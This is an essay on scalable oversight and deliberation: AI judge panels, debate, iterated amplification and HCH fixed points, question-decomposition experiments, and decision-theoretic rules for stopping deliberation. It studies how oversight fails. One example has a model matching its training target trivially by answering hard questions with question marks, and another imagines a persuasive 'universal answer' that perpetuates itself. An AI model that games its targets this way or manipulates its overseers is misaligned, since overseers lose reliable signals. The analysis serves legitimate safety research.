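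Correct dissenters don't necessarily hold out longer than mistaken ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed debates they had read. The majority started with a correct background belief in half of the conditions and a false one in the other half. Members of the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the minority gave in 53.8% of the time and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Dissenters who were right had been more confident than those who were wrong, but they gave up more often (25.8% against 17.7%).

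Mixed panels did better. With seven judges from several models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and this time dissenters who were wrong changed their answers more often than those who were right. Mixing models doesn't fully prevent conformity, since Shu's seven models came from seven companies and still conformed after one round.

Anyone who runs a panel of AI models should save their first independent answers and use any outside check, such as running the code, before the models see each other's verdicts. If the models disagreed at first but end up unanimous, the initial disagreement is a better guide to which cases need human review than the final consensus.

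### When the judge's own standards are in dispute

A debate about a drug's safety can end with a line in the patient's records that any competent judge would read the same way. But a debate about involving nurses when a patient uses drugs on the ward may end with the claim that a nurse's safety matters more than a patient's freedom to decide. If a clinician and a patient judge that claim differently, perfect play would lead to different answers depending on which of them is the judge, even though each one's opinion could be completely stable.

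More rounds with one judge can't show whether the verdict depends on that judge's standards. To find out, the organiser would have to hold the debate before several judges who are known to have different standards. If they all reach the same verdict, those differences don't affect the question being debated. If they split, the last claim in each debate shows what they disagree about. Another round may help if that claim is factual. If it is about how much safety or freedom should count, the judges need a vote or a compromise.

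Some of the proposed remedies for poor judging also work less well on questions of values. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already believes its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to people who judge better. A vote can cancel out independent errors on a factual question, but on a question of values it gives the answer that fits the majority's standards. There may also be no neutral way to establish who judges values better.

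They also ask whether debate could correct people's mistaken moral sentiments. They propose testing whether debates of two or three steps reduce bias on a subject where people tend to give biased answers on their own. This test would be worth running where nearly everyone agrees on what the bias is, for example if people judge the same act differently depending on who commits it. It would not help with a dispute over whether something is a bias.

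Kenton and colleagues expect AI judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from flattering or merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer. A long debate may also change the judge's standards, and the judge's approval afterwards is weak evidence that the change was an improvement, as it is with other ways of changing someone's values. The organiser can ask judges to write down before the debate what they think should count and how much, then show them afterwards how their standards have changed. Asking again a few weeks later, as researchers have done after some deliberative polls, would show whether the judges still accept the new standards when nobody is arguing for them.

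## Checking whether repeated amplification settles on one answer

Amplification trains a model on answers that a person worked out with the model's own help. Unlike in a debate, no opponent gains by exposing mistakes, so a mistake that the person and the model both accept can survive every round of training. A developer deciding when to stop has to check whether the answers have settled and whether training could have settled on different ones.

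### The loop and its fixed points

Christiano and colleagues proposed a loop in which a person, H, answers questions by putting subquestions to copies of a model, M, and M learns to imitate the resulting answers. To save H's time, a second model learns how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies, then takes H's place in producing the training data.

One of their examples is comparing two designs for a city's public transport. H might ask M how useful each design is, what it would cost and what could go wrong. To combine the replies, H has to make value judgments, such as how to weigh costs now against costs decades away. M is supposed to learn these judgments from H along with the facts.

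If Amplify(H, M) stands for the answers H gives with M's help, training has reached a fixed point when

M = Amplify(H, M).

HCH is the ideal version of this because it satisfies the equation exactly, while a trained model can only come close. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Christiano imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

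The equation can have one solution, many or none. Suppose a question asks for a number, H would answer 40 without help, and M currently answers 1,000.

| What H does with M's answer | M's next three answers | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeats it** | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | Every number |
| **Moves halfway from it to 40** | 520, 280, 160 | Only 40 |
| **Adds 1, thinking M is always a little low** | 1,001, 1,002, 1,003 | None |

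If H repeats M's answers, M looks stable from the first round, even though nobody has thought about the question. If H moves halfway, the distance to 40 halves each round, so the bound on the remaining distance applies with q = 0.5. To find out how much H relies on M, a developer could show H two altered versions of M's answer, 100 apart, on separate occasions. If H's answers are also about 100 apart, H is copying M.

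### Answers that keep themselves going

In a comment on Christiano's post, cousin_it objected that HCH might have strange fixed points. The machine could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes its user into returning the same answer. Every copy would then pass it on, and the equation would hold. In a milder version, every copy is convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof, because the copy it consulted was convinced too.

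Christiano agreed that HCH isn't uniquely defined, even for a particular person, unless the queries are well-founded, meaning that every chain of questions ends with someone who answers without asking anything further. He added that if a bad solution exists, developers must work to rule it out and can't count on a method magically finding the right one.

One remedy is to let H ask only questions that are simpler than the one H received. Another commenter, Vaniver, gives the example of a mathematician who can't prove a conjecture but could if three smaller results were true. Copies work on the smaller results and split them again until someone can prove each piece directly. The remedy suits mathematics better than ethics. A hospital's question about involving nurses quickly leads to asking how much a patient's freedom should count, which is hardly simpler.

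A recursion budget removes the need to rank questions by difficulty. H starts with, say, 1,000 queries and divides what is left among the copies, and a copy with none left has to answer alone. The answer may depend on the budget, so a developer should compare the answers from budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If they are the same, that is some evidence that a larger budget wouldn't change the answer, though a line of thought might only become useful at 100,000.

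The tree can also stop at random. Suppose H asks one question at a time, and one time in ten the copy who receives it has to answer without the machine. Even if H otherwise repeats whatever the machine says, the average answer moves a tenth of the way towards 40 each round, and 40 becomes the only fixed point. With ten questions at a time, a one in ten chance of stopping on each question is too low, because about nine of them would each lead to ten more. Unless the whole tree stops at once, the chance has to be at least 90% for the tree to be certain to end.

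These rules are stricter than some tasks require. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the task was to find the next stop on the shortest route through a network. The program that stood in for H sent M the same question again, sometimes picked a random neighbouring stop as an alternative, and kept whichever was closer to the destination by M's estimate. Repeating the question did no harm there because the program tested the reply against other options.

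### What a tree of ten levels could do

cousin_it also asked what HCH could achieve with limited resources: ten levels of people, ten queries each and one day of thinking per person. The number of people is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111,

so the tree takes about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million years of work. Nine-tenths of the people are on the bottom level, where they have one day and no help. The person at the top also has one day, and reads ten answers.

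Christiano guessed that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could pass each other references to material as well as messages. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what people at each level would spend their day doing. That is a good question, because anyone judging whether a piece of general relativity makes sense has to understand some of it themselves. If nobody can take in more than a day's worth of the work, three million years of it may be of little use.

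A limit on depth doesn't stop a persuasive mistake that starts inside the tree either. Suppose one person in a million writes a wrong answer so convincing that everyone who reads it passes it on. The tree would contain about 1,100 such answers, and at least one would almost certainly reach the top. If each reader instead had a one in ten chance of passing it on, the chance that any would reach the top would be about 1 in 100,000. So the result depends heavily on how carefully people read. Since they are all copies of one person, an argument that fools one will probably fool most of the others.

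### Why training can look settled and still be wrong

Real models imitate imperfectly, and small errors accumulate when hard questions depend on easier ones. One of the 2018 tasks is to find where an item ends up after many repeats of a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items. M can work out 32 shuffles by working out 16 and then another 16. Suppose M matches its training target 99% of the time on questions of every size, and any wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

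| Number of shuffles | M matches its target | M is right |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 99% | 99% |
| **4** | 99% | 97% |
| **8** | 99% | 93% |
| **16** | 99% | 86% |
| **32** | 99% | 73% |

More than a quarter of the answers about 32 shuffles would be wrong, even though the gap between M and Amplify(H, M) is 1% in every row. A developer who checked only that gap might conclude that training was nearly finished.

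In the experiments, M learned this task and four others almost as fast as a model trained directly on the right answers. This is evidence that the loop can be stable without any outside score. But a short program replaced H and always split the questions correctly, so the experiments don't show that people could do the same with messier questions.

The researchers also had to keep agreement on question marks from counting as success. Their program returned a question mark when the replies to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive. Training moved on to larger problems once M predicted at least 85% of its targets. The researchers excluded question marks from that figure because M could predict them easily without having learned the task. If M answered every hard question with a question mark, it could match its target perfectly, since H can't build an answer out of question marks.

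Developers can see stability only on the questions they test. If 200 questions drawn at random all get the same answer in two successive rounds, the answers to up to about 1.5% of similar questions could still be changing (at 95% confidence). For kinds of questions that weren't in the sample, the share could be much larger. Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions people care about. The test questions should cover both too, because a mistake about one common subquestion can spread to hundreds of answers.

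Even a thorough test of this kind only shows that M is near *a* fixed point. To check for others, a developer could train several models from different starting points, or with the questions in a different order, and compare their answers. If the answers differ, at least one model has settled on answers that H's judgment alone didn't determine. Even if they agree, the models may share a mistake that H makes every time.

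### Experiments on splitting questions

Amplification assumes that people can split a hard question into parts that someone can answer without seeing the whole. A 2018 experiment tested something similar by having 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical problems in relay, with ten minutes per person. They started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, a mistake in one line of code survived to the 41st person because nobody had time to find it. Only 25 of the problems had more than five people working on them, so practice and better notes might have helped.

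The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step, and a claim counted as true only if every step looked valid.

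Accuracy was 55% when judges saw the claim alone, 65% with quotations, and 69% with subclaims as well. But the researchers chose the rules for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data, and other rules gave accuracies between 55% and 67% for the longest arguments. They couldn't tell whether adding subclaims had helped.

Some of the errors show how people lose context when they split a text. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only the quotations couldn't know that the reviewer meant immature adults. For eight of the nine false claims accepted under one rule, judges had not noticed that important evidence was missing. Longer arguments might leave room for more context, but there are also more steps at which context can be left out.

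In later work, AI models did more of the splitting. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model breaks a question into subquestions and answers each one without seeing the original, so that a leading phrase in the original is less likely to bias the answers. It keeps adding subquestions until it signals that it has enough information. How well this stopping rule works depends on how well the model can judge what it still needs to know.

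#### What changed in 2026

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split questions into an average of about nine parts. People answered the roughly one-fifth of parts for which the model's confidence was low, and the model combined the answers. On the questions with the lowest model confidence, people's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points for understanding long texts and by 10 for looking up facts. Their accuracy didn't improve for detecting deception and fell by about 42 points for graduate-level science. These figures come from 122 questions across eight sources, so each depends on few cases.

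The failure on deception is the most useful result because the researchers could explain it. When a conversation was about gardening, the model produced subquestions about gardening, none of which asked whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could therefore answer every subquestion correctly and still miss any deception. More rounds of training on answers like these would make the model better at imitating answers to the wrong question.

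In a follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the model had to explain how each part related to the overall aim and could split unresolved parts again. Groups of three people answered each of 3,957 questions related to AI safety. Their overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with it, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Google's Gemini model got wrong by itself and rose by 11.5 points, to about 89%, on those it got right.

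People with the model's help were therefore closer to the H who repeats whatever M says. The design encouraged this. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. (The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, so some of the difference may have other causes.)

As a rough illustration, suppose a model learned these answers perfectly and people kept correcting 21.8% of its wrong answers and changing 11% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy would start at 63%, reach 64.5% after one round, and level off at about 67%. About one answer in seven would still switch between right and wrong each round, but overall accuracy would look stable because equal numbers would switch each way, as when equal numbers of experts on a panel change sides. Real mistakes would probably be less random, with the same hard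 questions staying wrong every round.

Neither team trained a model on the combined answers and ran the loop again. Their results so far suggest that a single round of help is worth imitating on some tasks but not on others. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes amplification as a way to produce training signals, whereas a person using a finished system usually has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. Being able to question that answer may matter more to them than whether the system's training reached a fixed point.

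"Sandwiching" could provide a check from outside the loop. A non-expert supervises a model capable of doing the task, and an expert evaluates the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses this set-up for software that people request in ordinary language. A developer could apply the same test after each round of amplification. If M's answers have stopped changing but the expert still finds as many faults as before, more rounds of the same loop are unlikely to help.

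### Whether HCH captures a person's enlightened judgment

Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he admitted that it had plenty of problems. Its main advantage over other ideals of reflection is that it describes a procedure, specifying who answers the questions, what help they have and how much time each of them gets. Coherent extrapolated volition, for example, leaves open how anyone would work out what people would want if they knew more.

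The description doesn't guarantee that the answers are wise. Every fixed point is trivially consistent, since a person who consults HCH gives the same answer as HCH. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, therefore asks for consistency "as a result of sufficiently humanlike deliberation". He would limit the tree or stop it at random so that its answers build up from people's actual thinking. This rules out an answer that every copy gives only because the others do, but not one that a copy invents and the others find convincing.

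Demski also notes that HCH amplifies a person as they are at one moment. Someone who thinks about a hospital's drug policy for ten years can learn from their mistakes, get better at asking questions and come to care about things they had overlooked. In HCH, each copy starts from the same state of mind and has to learn everything else from short written answers. If a clinician has never noticed how frightening it can be for patients to have their belongings searched, thousands of copies of that clinician may also fail to notice it.

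A defender of HCH can reply that ordinary research has the same weakness. If people could eventually solve a problem by themselves, then enough faithful copies of them, passing on careful notes, should be able to solve it too. That is plausible for problems where people can write down their progress, but less so for changes in a person's values, which often come from living through something or spending time with people who think differently. Using several people as H would add some variety.

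H also faces a trade-off in how far to trust the machine. According to Christiano, a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect their interests. In the earlier example, someone who ignores the machine always answers 40, which is their own judgment but no more enlightened than before. Someone who accepts everything could end up endorsing any number. A sensible person would accept what they can check and discount the rest, but this limits how far HCH can go beyond answers they could already recognise as good.

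Even if HCH has a single fixed point for each person, that point may differ between people. HCH might always involve nurses when a patient uses drugs on the ward if H is a clinician, but only sometimes if H is a patient. A developer could check for such differences by running the loop with both people and comparing the subquestions as well as the answers.

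## Weighing another round of deliberation against its cost

Another round of voting, a second panel or a longer debate takes time and money and delays the benefits of a decision. A simple stopping rule from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, is to continue as long as the expected gain from another round outweighs the expense and delay. The gain comes from the chance that people will make a different and better choice.

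### A worked example

Suppose a panel has to choose between options A and B. The right choice is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, and the panel thinks A is right with probability 0.8. Choosing A now has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. The panel expects another round to go in one of two ways.

| What the round produces | Chance | Probability that A is right afterwards | Value of A | Value of B |
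|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More support for A** | 0.9 | 0.85 | 7 | −7 |
| **A serious objection to A** | 0.1 | 0.35 | −3 | 3 |

Choosing the better option after the round is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6. That is 0.6 more than choosing now, so the round is worth running at a cost of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

The whole gain comes from the second row, where switching to B turns −3 into 3, a gain of 6 in one case out of ten. A panel that stuck with A whatever happened would average 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 3 = 6, the same as if it had never held the round.

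A round can therefore be worthless even if it changes people's minds, because it may not change the decision. If the objection lowered the probability of A only to 0.55, the panel would still choose A. But when a vote is as close to its threshold as it was on the nursing item, even a tiny shift could change the outcome.

The probability-weighted average of the two possible results must equal the panel's current confidence, and here it does: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.8. If the panel expects the round to lower its confidence on average, it should lower its confidence now.

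The calculation also assumes that the panel changes its mind for good reasons. Suppose the same swings came from conformity or a persuasive last speaker, and A was still right 80% of the time in both rows. Switching to B would then change the expected value from 6 to −6, and the round would lower the overall expected value to 4.8, even before subtracting its cost.

### Free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who can look at free evidence before choosing should never expect to do worse by looking. In symbols, if e is the result and a is an option, then

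average over e of [max over a of value(a, given e)] ≥ max over a of value(a).

A person who looks at more evidence can still do what they would have done anyway, so they expect to gain if some result would change their choice for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that Frank Ramsey had reached this result in an unpublished note and that Hosiasson gave a similar argument in 1931. Good's proof covers people who learn something for certain. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to people whose evidence is itself uncertain.

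Good's theorem holds only under several conditions, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its conclusion plainly false without them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list some ways it can fail. One is that other people may react to someone having sought information. A person who takes a genetic test and has to show the result to an insurer may lose the chance to buy affordable insurance.

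It also matters whether people can ignore what they learn. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers people who hold a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case within that range. Free information can leave them worse off if they must act on it, but not if they may disregard it. A city council that promises to adopt whatever a citizens' assembly recommends gives up this protection, though it may have good political reasons for doing so.

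### Looking more than one round ahead

London and Mohseni prove that if each round costs the same and the expected gains keep shrinking towards zero, the best policy is to stop once the next expected gain is smaller than the cost. But gains don't always shrink. Suppose the panel can consult independent reviewers, each of whom is right 70% of the time. One reviewer who favours B lowers the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.63, so the panel would still choose A, and a single review is worth nothing. Two who favour B lower it to 0.42, and the panel would switch to B. There is a 17% chance that both will favour B, which makes the pair of reviews worth 0.52. A panel that looked only one step ahead would miss this gain because it would never consult the first reviewer.

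Abraham Wald's sequential test, which he developed in the 1940s, avoids this mistake by fixing in advance how much evidence is enough. After each observation, the researcher calculates

Λ = probability of the evidence so far if A is right / probability of the same evidence if B is right.

The panel chooses A once Λ, the likelihood ratio of A to B, reaches (1 − β)/α, chooses B once it falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise continues. Here α is the acceptable chance of choosing A when B is right, and β is the acceptable chance of choosing B when A is right. Each reviewer who favours A multiplies Λ by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each who favours B divides it by the same factor, so the panel stops when one side is far enough ahead.

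| Acceptable error rate, both ways | Λ needed to choose A | Lead needed | Average number of reviews | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 4 | 2 | 3.4 | 15.5% |
| **5%** | 19 | 4 | 9.3 | 3.3% |
| **1%** | 99 | 6 | 14.8 | 0.6% |

Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average. A panel using the test still has to decide what error rates it can accept, and these should be lower when more is at stake.

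The test requires independent reviewers whose accuracy is known, which seriously limits its use in most deliberations. If three reviewers copy the first, a lead of four will be wrong 30% of the time instead of 3%. Panellists who have seen each other's votes, or AI models that have read each other's answers, can reach the threshold without adding much new evidence. The method suits fresh panels and outside checks better than further rounds with the same people.

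### When people are deliberating about the payoffs

In a dispute over values, people disagree about how good or bad each outcome would be, and deliberation may change their views on that too. Another round might persuade clinicians that a wrong policy would harm patients far more than they had thought. They could judge the worth of that round by their current values or by the values they would have afterwards, and the two judgments may conflict, as they would for Carlsmith's altruist deciding whether to read a novel that turns its readers into egoists.

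London and Mohseni offer a counterpart to Good's theorem for people who are unsure of their own values. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange and assume that whatever one gains the other loses. After reflecting, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so both can have what they want.

The same reasoning applies to a single panel. Suppose it values "always involve a nurse" at 6, and then notices that the nurse could be in the room or merely on call. It expects one version to be worth 8 and the other 4, but doesn't yet know which. The average is 6, but the panel expects to get 8 because it can pick the better version once it has worked out which one that is. London and Mohseni prove that this kind of reflection has a positive expected value if it uses no time or other resources, the person's present valuation equals the average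 of the valuations they expect to reach, and the versions might differ in value.

Reflection may also turn up an option that is better on every value at stake. For example, an on-call nurse might protect both staff safety and patients' freedom better than the existing proposals do. The panel could choose that option without deciding which value matters more. London and Mohseni prove only that this can happen, not that it is likely.

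Their result helps less with deeper disagreements. Much of the gain comes from noticing a better option, which would benefit even people whose values never changed. They also consider only more precise versions of commitments a person already has, not experiences that transform what the person cares about, so the theorem doesn't cover the altruist's novel.

#### Putting a price on moral information

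In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) estimate how much someone should pay to learn which moral view is right. They define moral information as anything that should change a person's confidence in a basic moral claim, such as an argument or an experience. They score each option under each moral view by the strength of the reasons for choosing it, then average the scores, weighted by the person's confidence in each view.

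In the main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. A malaria charity would produce one extra year of healthy human life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. A campaign for cage-free eggs would improve the lives of 3,800 hens for every $100. She is 99% sure that improving hens' lives has no moral value, but gives a 1% chance to the view that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. On that view the campaign is worth 3.8 million years, so its expected value is 38,000 years. That is less than the malaria charity's 100,000, so she should choose the malaria charity.

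If she could find out for certain which view was right, she would have a 1% chance of switching and gaining 3.7 million years. The information is therefore worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices. Real arguments are less reliable, so the book also considers how much she should pay to learn which side the philosophical literature favours.

| How often the literature is right | Chance that it favours the hens | Her confidence in the hens' view if it does | Worth paying up to |
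|---|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 1% | 100% | $3.7 million |
| **90%** | 10.8% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| **75%** | 25.5% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| **70%** | 30.4% | 2.3% | Nothing |

At 70%, she would still give to the malaria charity even if every philosopher she read sided with the hens, because most such findings would be false alarms.

In their book, MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating how reliable reflection is from how many months someone has spent on a moral question, how often they changed their mind, and how much better their later choices were. But a change of mind may not be an improvement. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that people who often revise their moral views may just be overconfident in whatever they read last. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this happens, but reply that self-interest and conformity also stop people from changing their minds when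 they should. Both errors are plausible, and counting past revisions can't show which is more common.

A more basic objection is that the $3.7 million assumes a year of human life is worth the same on both views. Someone who comes to think that hens matter more relative to people might believe either that hens matter much more than they had thought or that people matter much less. If we scale down the view that favors hens until the campaign is worth 100,000 years on it and the malaria grant about 2,600, the same information is worth only about $97,000.

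Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, argues that averages of this kind are undefined, even on very modest assumptions about what a moral theory is. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty & Information Value*, thinks people can sometimes, but not always, compare what is at stake on different moral views, so they would have to estimate the value of moral information case by case.

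An organiser can avoid some of this difficulty by asking each side to judge, by its own values, whether the benefits of another round outweigh its burdens. If clinicians and patients both think they do, they don't need a common scale. If only one side does, the organiser has to judge what is fair, and no calculation will settle that.

### Deliberating about how long to deliberate

Estimating the value of another round also takes time. The panel could ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin notes that people stop this regress in daily life and asks what would make stopping rational.

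The economist Barton Lipman treated the question of whether to deliberate further as a search for a fixed point. In *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991), a person can take $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. They could choose at once or try to test the number. If they don't know how hard the test is, they could buy a book of methods, but they may be unsure which book to buy. Lipman keeps adding these ways of deciding to the list of options until every way of resolving a doubt about the list is already on it. He proves that this complete list, the fixed point, always exists, though building it may take infinitely many steps.

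Lipman assumes that the person in the example picks whatever looks best to them, without having to build the list. The regress is instead treated as a task for the economist who wants to predict that choice. This lets economists describe, without contradiction, people with limited time as choosing the best way to decide, but it gives those people little help in choosing well, because their view of what is best may be badly mistaken.

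Harris's more practical answer is that a person must at any moment either decide now or think further, and should do whichever seems better on the considerations they already have. Someone who sees a five-cent coin in the gutter should decide quickly and save their attention for something else. Since thinking forever is almost never the best option, a real person doesn't need to consider infinitely many levels of deliberation.

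#### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people and organisations mostly *satisfice*. They set a standard for what is good enough and take the first option that meets it, instead of looking for the best one. They raise the standard if good options are easy to find and lower it if none turns up. Someone selling a house, for example, might accept the first offer above £300,000 without estimating what the next buyer would pay.

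A panel can apply this to its own deliberation by agreeing to act once it is at least 75% confident in an option and has heard the main objections. In the worked example, it would stop at a confidence of 0.8 and skip a round worth 0.6 that costs 0.5, losing only 0.1 by not calculating the round's value. If the payoffs were ten times as large and the round still cost 0.5, it would lose 5.5. The standard for "good enough" should rise with the stakes.

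The regress returns if the panel insists on finding the best possible standard. The panel can avoid this by reusing a standard from earlier decisions of the same kind and changing it only when the results have been poor. Delphi organisers do something similar when they adopt the usual limit of three rounds, though it would help if more of them checked the results.

### Decisions that people can reverse

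So far, the panel in the example has been unable to change its choice. Suppose instead that the payoffs build up evenly over ten years, 1 a year for the right option and −1 for the wrong one, and that a year's experience with A would give the panel the same information as another round. The panel could adopt A now and review it after a year. The first year is worth 0.6, and the other nine are worth nine-tenths of 6.6, or 5.94.

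| What the panel does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| **Chooses A permanently now** | 6.00 |
| **Pays 0.5 for another round, then chooses permanently** | 6.10 |
| **Adopts A now and reviews it after a year** | 6.54 |

Another round of deliberation is worth up to 0.6 before a permanent choice but only 0.06 before a reversible one, because then it would improve only the first year. Reversing a policy usually causes some loss too, but the panel has only a one in ten chance of needing to do so. The trial remains the better choice unless the loss from switching exceeds 4.4.

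Often only one of the options is permanent, as when a city decides whether to demolish a building. If A were permanent and B were not, the panel could choose B for a year to keep A available. That would be worth −0.6 + 5.94 = 5.34, less than choosing A at once, so keeping an option open is not always worthwhile. If the same payoffs were spread over 1,000 years, a year's delay would lose almost nothing and waiting would be worth 6.59. The argument for a long reflection before humanity does anything irreversible depends on a similar comparison.

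#### Binding for now

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson agree with Habermas that democratic decisions should be binding for a time but open to later challenge. Their first reason is that people's understanding is imperfect, so a decision that looks sound today may look worse as new evidence emerges. Their second is that people who lose a vote are more likely to accept the result if they have a chance of changing it.

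One of their examples is an Oregon state commission that ranked several hundred treatments in the early 1990s, mainly by cost and benefit, to decide which ones to fund for people on low incomes. It ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list, and most observers thought the new one was better. When legislators saw which treatments they would still have to cut, they found more money. Even much longer discussion beforehand might not have produced that response, because the legislators were reacting to an actual list.

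The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a harder case because nobody could undo it. Gutmann and Thompson argue that continued debate was still useful, since it could influence later choices such as the role of the United Nations in rebuilding the country. That is true, but further debate was of little use to people the war had already harmed.

In *The Provisionality of Deliberative Democracy*, Imbrisevic objects that calling decisions provisional hides a moral gap between deliberating and deciding. A government still imposes the decision on people who oppose it. A review date limits how long they wait for the decision to be reconsidered, but it doesn't justify what happens to them before then.

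#### When the trial never ends

Provisional decisions also tend to become permanent. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 as a three-year measure, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. Once a policy is in place, people make plans around it, those who benefit defend it, and its critics have to show why it should change. The staff who run a trial may also be the ones who judge it.

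An organiser can allow for this by letting r be the chance that the review takes place and the panel is willing to switch. The trial in the example is then worth 6 + 0.54r, or 6.27 at r = 0.5. Its value falls below the 6.10 from another round only if r is less than about 19%. This calculation applies only to an option that the panel would have chosen anyway. If people agree to a proposal only because it is a trial, and the review never happens, they are left with a policy they would have rejected as permanent.

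The strongest safeguard is to have the decision expire on a fixed date unless people vote to renew it, so that its supporters have to make the case for keeping it. But a good policy may lapse because nobody found time for the vote, and renewal can become a formality, as it has with the income tax. A hospital could try involving nurses every time on two wards for six months. It could say in advance how many injuries or early departures would count against the policy, and ask staff and patients from other wards to review it. The old policy returns unless they vote to continue the new one.
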